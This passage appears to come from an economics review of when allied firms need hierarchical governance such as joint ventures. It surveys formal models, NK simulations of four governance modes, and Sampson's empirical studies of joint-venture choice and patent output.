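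An alliance might do better than the merger if A and B will keep working together whatever happens, because A can then shade too. If each side shades by half of what it loses, a veto by B would make A lose 6 and inflict damage of 3 on B. B would lose only 2 by agreeing, so it agrees and shades by 1, which leaves a net gain of 3. But if each side shades by only a fifth of what it loses, A's response to a veto would reduce B's payoff by only 1.2, so B refuses. The alliance ends up 1.2 worse off than if the question had never arisen, while a merger would have produced a net gain of 3.4. In this example, the case for a common boss depends on how much disappointed partners can hurt each other.

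Full alignment removes this case for hierarchy as well. If both managers wanted the highest combined benefit, B would agree without resentment and the full gain of 4 would remain. A merger under the outside boss could at best match that result.

Even if both firms would gain from adopting the standard, they may both refuse, because neither can do better by saying yes alone when it expects the other to say no. Hart and Holmstrom set this aside by assuming that the firms will not settle for an outcome that is worse for both. In practice, a telephone call might be enough to avoid it. The firms do not face the harder question of which of several standards is best, because they have only one to consider and know exactly what it is worth.

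Trust also doesn't guarantee full alignment. Hart and Holmstrom point out that private benefits can represent different beliefs about a decision's consequences, so honest disagreement can block a standard too. A boss can end the deadlock, but staff who still think the decision is wrong may resent it. Both this benefit of authority and this drawback could remain even if partners completely trusted each other's honesty.

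Hart and Holmstrom's main illustration is the network company Cisco's purchase of StrataCom for $4.7 billion in 1996. StrataCom was the leading supplier of a new transmission technology that Cisco's operating system did not support. Three years earlier, the two companies and AT&T had agreed to work together on standards and products, but the effort apparently failed. Hart and Holmstrom suspect that StrataCom was reluctant because a common standard would have favoured Cisco, its much larger partner. On that reading, ownership solved a problem of unequal gains. The case shows an alliance giving way to hierarchy over a technical interface, but it gives little support to the idea that honest partners would also have needed common ownership.

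### Savings that require a common manager

Dessein, Garicano and Gertner (2010), in *Organizing for Synergies*, explain where a manager's bias might come from. In their model, a company makes two products and could save money by standardising how it manufactures them, but each would then suit its market less well. Managers are reluctant to take risks and need bonuses to work hard. The cheapest way to motivate them is to reward each for their own unit's results.

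Such a bonus makes a joint manufacturing manager too keen on standardisation. The company can correct this by also tying the manager's pay to the revenues of both products, but that adds risks the manager can do little to control. The company must therefore accept some combination of weaker effort, higher pay and biased decisions. If effort matters enough, the company may do better to keep the two manufacturing units separate and forgo the savings.

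An intermediate arrangement gives each product's manager a veto over standardisation. Everyone can keep a strong, narrow bonus, but the company standardises only when neither product suffers. It misses cases where one product would lose a little and the company would gain a lot. Two allied firms that have appointed a joint coordinator but kept their vetoes are in a similar position.

Unlike in the two previous models, integration is still the better choice in this one when interests are fully aligned. If everyone worked hard for the common good without a bonus, integration would lose its incentive costs and keep its savings. But the model assumes that only a manager in charge of both manufacturing operations can find and achieve those savings. It therefore supports putting certain tasks under one manager, and does not show whether two teams in close contact could have found the same savings.

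### When communication is costly

These three models include no cost for sending or reading a message. Some recent work includes such a cost but keeps the parties' interests identical, so it comes closer to Gulati and Singh's question.

*Organizing Modular Production* (Matouschek, Powell and Reich, 2025) models a product made of modules, where decisions need closer coordination within a module than across modules. Each person knows one local condition and makes one decision. A principal chooses who tells whom about their condition, and every link has a cost. The model yields a rule for which links are worth their cost. The principal designs the network, but the members still make the decisions. In an alliance, this would support planning communication channels jointly, and the partners could write that plan into a contract.

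In *Horizontal or Vertical?*, Perry (2026) compared two ways of informing a busy decision-maker. The decision-maker can meet two subordinates separately, or meet one who has already talked to the other. All three have the same goal. Longer meetings produce clearer reports, but the decision-maker has less time for them than the subordinates do.

If the subordinates communicate equally well, separate meetings are always better, however long the two could have spent preparing a joint report, because an intermediary adds another step at which information can become unclear. An intermediary can be better if one subordinate is easier for the decision-maker to understand and the two have enough time together. Suppose the decision-maker has one hour, each subordinate has four, and the subordinates are equally accurate. In one case covered by the model's formulas, the expected squared error is 1.50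 with separate meetings and 1.57 with an intermediary. If the second subordinate's reports are four times as noisy for a meeting of the same length, the errors become 2.00 with separate meetings and 1.70 with an intermediary.

This supports using a liaison who understands both partners' technical language. It gives less support to a chain of command, because Perry assumes a single decision-maker under both arrangements, and the intermediary only combines information. The advantage is also limited, because the intermediary needs more time to talk to all the subordinates as their number rises.

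*Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (Libgober, 2026) models a headquarters that has too little attention to follow every worker and can group workers into teams. Larger teams give headquarters fewer groups to follow but make it harder for each worker to adapt to local conditions. If all conditions become more variable in the same proportion, the best team size does not change, because both kinds of loss grow equally. Larger teams become more attractive when the added variation is of a kind headquarters does not follow. If headquarters gains more attention, teams should become smaller. Whether greater uncertainty calls for more structure therefore depends on what headquarters can track.

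Experiments with AI agents provide a rough comparison. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), researchers trained agents on collective rewards and let chief-executive agents hire their own teams. Early in training, every specialist typically reported directly to the chief executive. Later, chief executives increasingly hired lead engineers and other intermediate managers. The researchers connect this with a 1994 result by Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont, who showed that the efficient network usually runs through a hub when processing information is costly. The organisations had a chief executive from the start, so the experiment is much better evidence about how many layers a hierarchy should have than about whether equal partners need one.

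At least one recent argument for centralisation concerns incentives rather than communication. *Too Big to Monitor?* (2025) models a network whose members benefit from each other's monitoring. Members can leave the work to others, so once the network is large enough, central monitoring does better even if it costs more. The argument would not hold if all members cared only about the common result.

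Delay is a more serious difficulty for tightly coupled work. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, asked when agents with a common goal should act on their own current information and when they should act on an older picture of the whole network. Current local information is better when

τ/T > ½ ln(1/(1 − η)),

where τ is the age of the full picture and T measures how slowly conditions change. When a reading is T old, the best forecast of the current condition is about 37% of the old value, measured from the average. The share η measures how much of the avoidable loss remains when each agent knows only its own current condition.

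In the two-lab example, η is 0.44 when k = 1 and 0.79 when k = 4. If T is ten weeks, a complete picture is better than current local knowledge if it is less than about three weeks old when k = 1, or about eight weeks old when k = 4. With stronger coupling, it is worth waiting longer for a complete picture, which is the clearest support in the recent theory for Gulati and Singh's intuition.

Agents often need information about only part of the system, however. In a numerical example with 64 agents in a ring, Moeller and Krishnamachari increased the distance over which conditions affected an agent's best decision from 0.7 to 6 steps. The best viewing distance rose from one step to five, at which each agent took account of only 11 of the 64 agents, including itself.

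Agents in the comparison must also give up their current local reading when they use the older, wider picture. Moeller and Krishnamachari point out that agents who could keep both would do at least as well, since they could ignore whatever did not help. For two aligned labs, a weekly report on the whole project would then be at least as useful as weekly orders based on the same report. Orders would have an advantage if the labs lacked the time or expertise to work out what the report meant for their next step.

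## A simulation of four ways to govern an alliance

The labs and managers in these formal models know how each decision would affect the result, and lack only information about each other. In joint research, the partners often don't know which combination of choices will work, so they have to try some. *Governing Collaborative Activity* (Aggarwal, Siggelkow and Singh, 2010) simulates this search under four forms of alliance governance. It tests the central idea of the 1998 article, which Singh also co-wrote, by varying how interdependent the partners' choices are.

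### Searching for a good combination

The simulation uses the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. An organisation faces N yes-or-no choices, and the payoff from each depends on K of the others. For each choice, the computer draws a random payoff between 0 and 1 for every combination of that choice and the ones that affect it. The organisation's performance is the sum of its payoffs divided by the highest possible total, so a performance of 1 means it has found the best combination of choices.

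An invented example shows why the search is difficult. Two AI labs each decide whether to keep an old format for their test results or switch to a new one.

| Formats in use | Lab 1's payoff | Lab 2's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Lab 1 new, lab 2 old | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lab 1 old, lab 2 new | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both new | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

If both labs start with the old format, a joint manager who can change only one lab's format at a time will never switch, because either change would cut the total from 1.2 to 0.8. A combination that no single change can improve is called a local peak.

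Two labs that each look only at their own payoff do better in this case. Lab 1 switches because its payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The joint manager would have refused this step, which leaves lab 2 with 0.1. Lab 2 then switches too, and they reach the best combination, in which each gets 0.8.

The two firms in the simulation have 12 choices between them, giving 4,096 possible combinations. Each firm has four private choices, such as how much to spend on branding an existing product, and two alliance choices, such as whether to assign a particular engineer to the joint project. Aggarwal and colleagues compared four patterns of interdependence, each adding links to the one before, and more links create more local peaks.

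| Pattern | Which choices affect one another | Local peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Only choices of the same kind within the same firm | 18 |
| Linked alliance | Also the two firms' alliance choices | 35 |
| Alliance linked to both firms | Also the alliance choices and both firms' private choices | 198 |
| Full interdependence | All 12 choices | 315 |

### Who decides, and in what order

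The four modes of governance differ in who controls the choices, who moves first and whose profit counts. A decision-maker in the model can be a single manager or a committee.

| Mode | Who controls what | Order of moves | What each tries to increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Each firm controls its own six choices | Both firms at once | Its own profit |
| Self-governing alliance | An alliance manager controls the four alliance choices, and each firm its four private ones | Alliance manager, then both firms at once | The manager: the alliance's profit. Each firm: its private profit plus half the alliance's |
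| Ratified alliance | The same, but both firms must accept the manager's proposals | Both firms at once, then the alliance manager | The same |
| Integrated | One decision-maker controls all 12 choices | One move | The combined profit |

These modes do not match the legal forms of alliance exactly. The modular mode resembles an arm's-length contract. An equity joint venture has its own management for the joint work, so it resembles a self-governing alliance, or a ratified one if the parents' directors can block its decisions. The integrated mode goes further, because one decision-maker also runs the partners' private business. *Partnering in a Haze* (Agarwal, Aggarwal and Singh, 2015), a follow-up that uses the same four modes, gives Renault and Nissan as an example, because a single leadership ran both carmakers. Good results for the integrated mode therefore support something close to a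 merger more than they support an ordinary joint venture.

The ratified alliance has the most elaborate procedure. In each period, both firms first consider changes to their private choices. Each decides without knowing what the other is about to do, and makes a change if it would raise the firm's private profit plus half the alliance's profit. The alliance manager sees the results, ranks the possible changes to the four alliance choices by the alliance's profit alone, and sends the list to both firms. A firm accepts a proposed change only if the change would not reduce its own profit.

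Suppose the manager's favourite proposal would raise the alliance's profit by 0.5 but reduce firm 1's private profit by 0.3. Firm 1 refuses because its share of the alliance's gain would be only 0.25, even though the two firms together would gain 0.2. A less ambitious proposal that raises the alliance's profit by 0.1 and affects nothing else gives each firm 0.05, so both accept it.

Aggarwal and colleagues also varied the decision-makers' ability to search. With the weakest ability, each decision-maker examines one randomly chosen change to a single choice per period. With the strongest, each examines every possible change to one or two of the choices it controls. Every simulation ran for 200 periods from a random starting point, and the results are averages over 10,000 sets of payoffs.

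### What hierarchy gains and loses

When the groups of choices are separate, hierarchy only slows improvement. With the weakest search, the integrated mode reaches a performance of 0.849 by period 10, compared with 0.898 for the modular mode and about 0.917 for the two alliance modes. Three decision-makers can examine three changes at once without interfering with each other. By period 200, all four modes have reached 0.93.

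With full interdependence, the partners get in each other's way. Aggarwal and colleagues count a coordination failure whenever total profit falls from one period to the next. They also count sticking points, which are combinations of choices that the partners would never leave under a given mode of governance. With fewer sticking points, the partners explore more widely.

| Full interdependence | Modular | Self-governing | Ratified | Integrated |
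|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest search** | | | | |
| Performance at period 10 | 0.747 | 0.768 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Performance at period 200 | 0.842 | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Coordination failures | 10.3 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Sticking points | 84 | 98 | 193 | 315 |
| **Strongest search** | | | | |
| Performance at period 10 | 0.690 | 0.780 | 0.781 | 0.912 |
| Performance at period 200 | 0.747 | 0.831 | 0.795 | 0.912 |
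| Coordination failures | 71.6 | 32.4 | 42.9 | 0 |
| Sticking points | 9 | 20 | 50 | 52 |

With the weakest search, hierarchy improves coordination but reduces exploration. The integrated mode leads at period 10 because it never accepts a joint loss. For the same reason, it gets stuck at any of the 315 local peaks it reaches, as the joint manager of the two labs did. The modular firms make many more mistakes, but some move them away from a mediocre combination. By period 200 they perform best, while the integrated mode ties for last with the ratified alliance.

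The integrated mode's disadvantage is small, however. At period 200, it comes last only with the weakest search, where 0.013 separates the best mode from the worst. It leads with each of the three stronger search abilities, by 0.08 with the strongest. A manager who can change two choices at once can escape many local peaks directly, just as a joint manager could switch both labs to the new format in one step.

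Stronger search lowers the modular mode's performance from 0.842 to 0.747, even though only about 9 sticking points remain. Each firm keeps finding changes that benefit itself but disrupt the other, and total profit drops in about 72 of the 200 periods.

In the integrated mode, which has the strongest search, one manager controls all 12 choices and examines 78 possible changes every period. A modular firm examines 21, and each decision-maker in the two alliance modes examines 10. The simulation leaves out the overload that Galbraith expected at the centre, so the integrated mode's large lead overstates what a real centre could achieve.

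With the strongest search, the ratified alliance has more coordination failures than the self-governing one and performs worse, so more oversight does not always improve coordination in the simulation. Aggarwal and colleagues trace this to the order of moves. An alliance manager who moves first and needs no approval can raise the alliance's profit considerably. Each firm receives half of that profit, so it then has more to lose and finds fewer private changes worth making. In the ratified alliance, the firms move first, before profit has risen that much, and are more likely to make changes that hurt each other. A joint venture whose parents keep their vetoes could have a similar weakness.

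Partners can also increase or reduce integration by changing the alliance's scope. When Aggarwal and colleagues gave the alliance manager six of the 12 choices instead of four, the alliance modes behaved more like the integrated mode, and with only two they behaved like the modular mode.

### Alliances with some links

Full interdependence is an extreme case, because allied firms usually keep much of their business separate. Aggarwal and colleagues report the two intermediate patterns only in a statistical analysis, but the 2015 follow-up gives both patterns' results for the strongest search at period 200. It also adds a pattern in which each firm's private choices are linked to its own alliance choices but not to its partner's.

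| Links between choices | Modular | Self-governing | Ratified | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among alliance choices | 0.948 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| Also between each firm's private choices and its own alliance choices | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.949 |
| Also between each firm's private choices and its partner's alliance choices | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.879 | 0.922 |

If the alliance choices are linked only to each other, a manager who oversees just the joint work does as well as one who oversees everything. This would be true of two labs whose detector project had little effect on the rest of their research, however closely they worked together on the detector.

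If each firm's alliance work and its own private business also depend on each other, the modular mode does as well as the integrated one. The two alliance modes do worse because a separate manager makes some choices that are closely tied to others inside the firm. Integration clearly outperforms the other modes only when each firm's private business also depends on what its partner does in the alliance. The need for hierarchy therefore depends on which choices are linked as well as on the number of links, so it does not rise steadily with that number, contrary to a simple reading of Gulati and Singh. Martynov (2022), in *Complexity, Dynamic Capabilities, and Boundaries of the Firm*, likewise found no single best form in a related simulation of two firms.

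The statistical analysis by Aggarwal and colleagues covers all four of their patterns, with 640,000 simulated results at period 200. A fall in total profit in an additional 10% of the periods is associated with a loss of performance of about 0.016 when only the alliance choices are linked, 0.027 when private choices are linked to them, and 0.043 with full interdependence. Exploration helps in every pattern, but with dense links a typical difference in coordination matters more than a typical difference in exploration. Some of the relationship between coordination and performance is built in, because a coordination failure is defined as a fall in the same profit that performance measures.

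These comparisons assume that the partners know which choices are linked, but the follow-up also tested partners who do not. In its pattern with links to the partner's alliance choices, the integrated mode's performance falls to 0.749 if the partners overlook those links, and the self-governing alliance does best, with 0.795. The self-governing alliance also leads, with 0.845 against 0.816, if the partners wrongly believe that the two firms' private choices are linked as well. The partners in this simulation never learn from their errors, which probably exaggerates the damage. Still, the advantage of the most hierarchical form depends on the same foresight that Gulati and Singh's argument assumes.

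### Starting loose and integrating later

Since loose structures explore well and integrated ones coordinate well, an organisation might start with a loose structure and integrate later. Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, found that this sequence gives the best long-term performance in a single company whose choices are highly interdependent. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006), in *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*, illustrate it with a company that has eight fully interdependent choices. Two departments decide separately for 50 periods, then one manager takes over all eight choices. The departments' early search usually leads the company to a promising group of combinations, and the manager then finds a good one among them. By period 200, this company outperforms both a permanently divided and a permanently integrated company.

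Rivkin and Siggelkow compare this with the discount broker Charles Schwab, which set up a separate online unit in 1995. The unit developed its own software, a flat price per trade and a limited service. Customers found the two sets of prices confusing, and in 1998 Schwab merged the unit back into the company, keeping some of the unit's innovations. Rivkin and Siggelkow acknowledge that Schwab may have been correcting a mistake, but the simulation shows that separating a unit and later merging it back could also be a sensible plan.

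The benefit disappears if the choices are independent. A company that already has a nearly ideal combination also does better by staying integrated, because a period of separate search may lead it away from that combination. Separate search also gives worse results in the short run, which partners with a deadline may be unable to accept.

An alliance following this sequence would begin with separate teams under a contract and create a common management once the partners know roughly what works. Srikanth and Puranam's software projects suggested the opposite order, with a strong coordinator at first and a weaker one after people had learned common procedures. Which order is better probably depends on whether the partners mainly lack a good plan or a common way of working. Changing the form of an alliance requires new negotiations and perhaps new capital, whereas companies in the simulations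 reorganise for free.

### Self-interest and the cost of governing

The alliance simulation also leaves out the cost of governing. The integrated mode requires no legal fees, capital, salaries or meetings, and its instructions arrive instantly. It leads the modular mode by 0.038 when private choices are linked to the partner's alliance choices, but that lead could disappear if the firms had to pay for the common management.

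The simulation does not remove conflicts of interest, which is a more serious limitation for Gulati and Singh's argument. Its decision-makers never deceive anyone, but each counts only the profit assigned to it. Moving from the modular to the integrated mode replaces two decision-makers with one and two selfish aims with a common one. The simulation therefore cannot show how many of the modular firms' failures would remain if both firms wanted the highest total profit.

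Incentives clearly account for some of them. In one variation with full interdependence, Aggarwal and colleagues credited firm 1 with three quarters of the alliance's profit and firm 2 with one quarter. Firm 2 became more willing to help its private business at the alliance's expense, so it gained while firm 1 lost, and in some cases their joint profit fell.

Self-interest can also weaken hierarchy. Rivkin and Siggelkow simulated a company in which department managers send proposals to a chief executive. When the managers examined more options, the company as a whole explored less, because the managers could find enough proposals that suited their own departments and withhold the rest from the chief executive. Honest partners with a common goal would have no reason to withhold proposals, so removing self-interest would improve the hierarchical modes as well as the loose ones.

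In an earlier simulation, described in *Balancing Search and Stability*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2003) did vary the incentives, rewarding subordinates either for their department's performance or for the whole firm's. They found that firm-wide rewards do not always make oversight from the top less valuable, contrary to the usual view. They also found that a hierarchy reduces long-term performance in some circumstances.

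The two labs show how people with the same goal could still need some coordination. Suppose lab 1 uses the new format, lab 2 uses the old one, and both want the highest total, which is now 0.8. Lab 1 sees that switching back to the old format would raise the total to 1.2. Lab 2 sees that switching to the new format would raise it to 1.6. If both switch at once, they exchange formats and the total stays at 0.8. In the next period they face the same problem in reverse, and they could keep exchanging formats forever. A joint manager would stop this, but so would a rule that only one lab may change its format at a time. If the labs could talk, they would both choose the new format.

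## Statistical studies of which alliances become joint ventures

Researchers who study real alliances have to work out from public records which choices depend on one another and who controls them, whereas a programmer sets both in a simulation. For their 1998 article, Gulati and Singh collected 20 years of alliance announcements from three industries worldwide, ranked the legal forms by the strength of their hierarchical controls, and tested which features of an alliance explained the form its partners chose.

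In statistical work on alliances, anticipated coordination costs and appropriation concerns both influenced the choice of form. This work focused mainly on features that make the partners' tasks depend on one another, such as sharing complementary technology, sharing production facilities or developing a product together.

Announcements describe what the partners planned when they chose the alliance's form, which suits a theory about what partners anticipate. But they don't show how difficult the partners expected the work to be. Nobody asked the managers how many meetings, changes or misunderstandings they foresaw, or whether this affected their decision. Gulati and Singh inferred expected coordination costs from the type of work, so the same pattern could have other explanations.

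### Two explanations for the same pattern

Most features that make joint work harder to coordinate also make it easier for a partner to cheat.

| Feature of the alliance | Why coordination may be harder | Why opportunism may be a greater risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint product development | Each partner's design choices affect the other's | Neither can easily tell how hard the other is trying |
| Shared complementary technology | Partners combine technologies that each only partly understands | Each reveals know-how that the other lacks |
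| Shared production facilities | Partners have to agree on schedules and changes | Each depends on equipment that it may struggle to use elsewhere |
| Manufacturing or marketing as well as research | More teams have to exchange information | Each partner sees more of the other's routines and plans |
| More than two partners | There are more links to manage | It is harder to see who is contributing |

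Gulati and colleagues conceded in 2012 that the two accounts overlap for research alliances. Partners that do a lot of joint research tend to form joint ventures, perhaps because they find it hard to monitor each other or because they expect complex and unclear dependencies between their tasks. Gulati and colleagues called for research to separate the two mechanisms.

The usual remedy is to measure appropriation concerns too and hold them constant. This works only if the measure is accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 200 alliances involve joint product development, and that partners fear leakage in 60 of those 100 but in only 20 of the others. Fear is the only thing that affects whether partners form a joint venture, and 30% of those who fear leakage form one, compared with 5% of the rest. A researcher who cannot observe fear uses a stand-in, such as the strength of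 patent law, that misclassifies a quarter of the alliances.

| Alliances compared | Joint ventures, with joint development | Joint ventures, without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 10% |
| Stand-in indicates fear | 25% | 16% |
| Stand-in indicates no fear | 13% | 7% |
| Partners really fear leakage | 30% | 30% |
| Partners really do not | 5% | 5% |

The researcher would conclude that joint development and fear of leakage both matter, even though joint development has no effect. Likewise, if coordination costs were the only real cause, a poor measure of interdependence would make leakage appear to matter when it did not. A study that finds support for both reasons, as the 1998 one did, is therefore weaker evidence for each than it seems.

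### Partners who know very different things

Sampson looked for a case where the two accounts predict opposite choices and found one in alliances between firms with very different technical knowledge.

Two firms that know nearly the same things have little to teach each other and little to steal. As their knowledge diverges, it becomes harder to share and each firm has more to lose, so both accounts predict more joint ventures. But a firm needs some related knowledge to understand and use what a partner reveals, an ability Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named absorptive capacity. Partners with no knowledge in common would have trouble copying each other, which should reduce the fear of leakage, but they would also have the most trouble communicating. At this extreme, joint ventures should become less common if firms use them mainly to protect knowledge, and more common if firms use them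 mainly to share it.

Sampson tested this on 232 research alliances that telecommunications equipment firms formed with partners from the same country between 1991 and 1993. Only 15 were joint ventures. The study left out international alliances because firms may form those to enter a foreign market. It measured the difference between two firms' knowledge from the classes to which the US patent office had assigned their patents:

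diversity = 1 − Σ aₛbₛ / √(Σ aₛ² × Σ bₛ²),

where aₛ and bₛ are the numbers of patents that the two firms hold in class s. Suppose one firm has three patents for antennas and four for switches, and the other has four for switches and three for optical cables. Their diversity is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. Firms whose patents fall into identical classes in the same proportions score 0, and firms with no class in common score 1.

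Joint ventures became more likely as diversity rose to 0.88, then less likely above that level. For a two-firm, research-only project of middling ambition, the estimated chance of becoming a joint venture is about 1% at a diversity of 0.75, 16% at 0.88 and 1.4% at 1. Sampson concluded that concern about opportunism explains the choice better than the need to share knowledge does. The study also cites Foss's argument that honest partners could develop good ways of sharing knowledge without common ownership.

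The design is clever, but the evidence for the downturn is weak. Of the 232 alliances, 174 have a diversity of exactly 1, so the rest of the curve is estimated from only 58. Joint ventures and contractual alliances had almost the same average diversity, so the result depends on joint ventures being relatively common at scores a little below 1. The full model correctly predicted the form of 93.1% of the alliances, slightly fewer than the 93.5% it would have got right by predicting "contract" every time.

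A score of 1 is also hard to interpret. Two firms with a handful of patents each may share no patent class even though their engineers could understand one another. Firms with truly separate expertise may not need to work closely. For example, one may design a radio and the other the software that runs on it, with a fixed interface between them. Sampson acknowledges that the knowledge-based prediction holds only if the partners want access to each other's very different knowledge. If they divide the work instead, coordination costs also fall when their expertise differs most, and both accounts predict fewer joint ventures.

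The pattern did not reappear in a larger sample. Sampson's *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* covers 464 alliances from the same industry and years, this time including international ones. Although 65 of them were joint ventures, technological diversity had no clear effect on the choice of form, and the estimates were smaller than their margins of error. The most direct support for the transaction cost account is therefore a small and rather fragile result.

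The type of work predicted the form more consistently. In the smaller sample, a research project between partners with no patent class in common has a 1.4% chance of becoming a joint venture. Adding manufacturing, marketing or supply raises this to about 8%. If the partners are also trying to develop a next-generation technology, it rises to about 23%. Both features plausibly increase coordination costs as well as the risk of opportunism, so this stronger result does not help to decide between the two explanations.

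### Legal protection and uncertainty

Comparing countries is another way to separate the two reasons, because stronger patent law makes leakage less damaging without making the engineers' work easier to coordinate. Among the 464 alliances, Sampson found fewer joint ventures when the partners' home countries protected intellectual property well. The effect disappeared once the analysis included broader measures of the legal system, but partners from countries with a weaker rule of law or more corruption still formed more joint ventures.

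This supports the transaction cost account, because there is no obvious reason why better courts would reduce how much two engineering teams need to communicate. However, alliances in the same sample with weaker legal protection also tended to have partners from more distant cultures, who may find it harder to work together. The analysis includes a measure of cultural distance, which was also associated with more joint ventures. Sampson attributes this to the need for closer monitoring and integration, which again combines the transaction cost and coordination explanations.

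Casciaro (2003), in *Determinants of governance structure in alliances*, distinguished uncertainty about whether a partner will cooperate from uncertainty about the task and about strategy. If firms use equity mainly to guard against cheating, doubts about a partner's cooperation should predict well whether they choose it. Casciaro concluded that these doubts do not predict the choice in any straightforward way. Uncertainty about the task and about strategy was an important influence, because it makes partners coordinate more and adapt their plans.

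This is close to what Gulati and Singh's argument predicts, and the study considered doubts about the partner separately. But the result is still ambiguous, because uncertain research makes partners adjust more often and also makes it harder for them to judge each other's behaviour. If an experiment fails, a firm may not know whether its partner was unlucky or put its weaker staff on the project. Task uncertainty can therefore increase the need for protection even between partners who begin with no particular doubts about each other.

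Evidence on earlier alliances between the same partners does not settle the matter either. Gulati and colleagues report that Gulati's 1995 study found fewer joint ventures among partners who had worked together before. Sampson found no clear effect in the sample of 232 or the sample of 464. Both accounts predict fewer joint ventures among partners with a shared history, so Sampson's results fit both equally poorly.

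### Partners also choose how closely to work

All these tests are about which legal form the partners chose for their joint work, with the work itself taken as given. But partners also decide how much to do together, and they can keep the project small if they are afraid of leakage.

In *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, Oxley and Sampson (2004) studied 208 research alliances that began in 1996 and involved electronics or telecommunications equipment firms. They classed an alliance as narrow if it covered only research and development, and as broad if the partners also manufactured or marketed together. They found that 63% were narrow. This is somewhat surprising, because other studies have found that companies develop products faster when researchers, manufacturing staff and marketing staff work in parallel and talk often. Oxley and Sampson suggested that many firms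 give up these advantages to avoid revealing too much.

The estimates support the prediction that direct competitors are especially cautious. Two firms from different countries and industries have about a 54% chance of forming a broad alliance if neither is a market leader, they want to make an incremental improvement, and they have no patent class in common. The chance falls to 33% if they come from the same country, and to 17% if they also share a main industry. None of the 37 alliances that combined research with marketing alone was between firms in the same industry.

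The effect of a shared industry is only weakly significant in these estimates, and a shared country is a rough sign of competition. An international alliance may include marketing because each partner knows its own market, even if neither partner is worried about leakage. Sampson excluded international alliances from the sample of 232 for the same reason.

Oxley and Sampson also found that firms with more similar technology formed broader alliances, particularly ones that included manufacturing. They attribute this to absorptive capacity, since partners must understand each other's working methods to manufacture jointly. Ease of coordination therefore seems to influence how closely partners decide to work together. Firms that expect great difficulty may never attempt a project that would need a joint venture.

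The published correlation implies that about 31% of broad alliances became joint ventures, compared with 14% of narrow ones. Oxley and Sampson found that broader plans led partners to choose a joint venture, and that having a joint venture also encouraged them to take on more together.

This is a problem for any study that treats interdependence as the cause and legal form as the effect. If joint ventures encourage closer work, the two will be correlated even when no one chose the form with coordination in mind, and the study will overestimate the effect of interdependence. Selection can also make interdependence appear to matter less, because distrustful partners tend to avoid close work, leaving close alliances to relatively trusting partners who need less protection. Without knowing the size of each bias, one cannot tell whether the 1998 result overstates or understates the effect of coordination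 costs.

Partners from the same industry were no more likely than others to form a joint venture. This also fits poorly with a simple version of the transaction cost account, since competitors should have the most reason to fear each other. These partners seem to have protected themselves mainly by doing less together. Joint ventures may suit partners who are worried enough to want protection but not so worried that they avoid close work altogether.

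### Did joint ventures produce more innovation?

Firms that choose a joint venture because they expect coordination problems may be wrong to do so. Judging the choice requires comparing the results of joint ventures with those of other alliances.

Sampson compared the patents that firms in the 464 alliances later obtained. Sampson first estimated how likely an alliance was to become a joint venture based on features including the number of partners, the ambition of the research, any activities besides research, and the legal systems involved. Sampson treated a high probability as a sign of a high risk of opportunism, on the theory that this risk leads firms to choose joint ventures.

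Sampson then counted the patents each firm applied for in the four years after the alliance began, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. Separate models for contracts and joint ventures accounted for the firm's earlier patents and for the fact that firms do not choose a form at random. Sampson used these models to estimate the weighted patent count of firms with the apparently wrong form, and what that count would have been with the right one.

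| Estimated risk of opportunism | Weighted patents, contract | Weighted patents, joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 107 | 26 |
| High | 109 | 113 |

Firms that formed an unnecessary joint venture lost about three quarters of their expected patents, while firms that would have benefited from one but didn't form it lost about 4%. These figures exclude alliances near the line between low and high risk. When Sampson included them, joint ventures still had far fewer patents than other alliances in the low-risk group (32 against 107), and their advantage in the high-risk group grew to 124 against 111.

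Sampson suggests that joint ventures slow decisions, make the choice of projects more political and discourage unusual ideas. Partners with only a contract may protect themselves in other ways, for instance by each taking responsibility for a separate stage of the research, which would also make their work less interdependent. Frankort (2013) argued that an industry's norms of collaboration can also make arm's-length governance a credible substitute for equity ownership in technology alliances.

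The study describes its alliances by their risk of opportunism, but it is also useful evidence about coordination. Most of the features that mark an alliance as risky, such as having many partners or adding manufacturing to research, also make it hard to coordinate. If a joint venture helped greatly with either problem, it should have a large advantage in the high-risk group, but the advantage is only 4% to 12%. For research alliances, this casts doubt on Gulati and Singh's premise that hierarchical controls save more than they cost, at least when the controls come with shared ownership.

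Some of the more detailed estimates are also unfavourable to joint ventures. Other things being equal, firms in joint ventures with more than two partners obtained about 79% fewer weighted patents than firms in joint ventures with two. The number of partners made no clear difference in contractual alliances. Joint ventures that pursued next-generation technology also had fewer patents than those with more modest aims, while contractual alliances again showed no clear difference. The patent counts show no sign of the expected pattern, in which a central organisation is most useful when there are many partners or the task is uncertain.

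The effect of technological diversity is more mixed. Patent output peaked at a diversity of 0.75 in joint ventures and 0.63 in contractual alliances. Sampson takes this to mean that joint ventures help firms benefit from partners whose technology is less like their own, as the knowledge-based view predicts. But at a diversity of 1, where partners have no patent class in common, estimated output in joint ventures was 11% of its peak, compared with 26% in contractual alliances.

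These results support only cautious conclusions. The patents belong to whole companies, most of whose research may have nothing to do with the alliance. Joint ventures may take on longer projects, whose results would not appear within four years. If a joint venture holds patents in its own name, the parents' totals may not include all of them. Patent counts also miss some of the main benefits of good coordination, such as fewer delays and less repeated work. Partners may also have had good reasons, not recorded in the data, for a choice that looks wrong.

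The database records each alliance's form only at the start, but partners can change it later. *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances* (Reuer and Ariño, 2000) found that firms tend to change an alliance's governance if the original structure did not suit it. Some of the joint ventures that Sampson classed as unnecessary may therefore have changed form within the four years. The finding also suggests that partners do not always foresee what an alliance will need, which limits what we can infer about coordination costs from their first choice.

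### Data that could separate the two reasons

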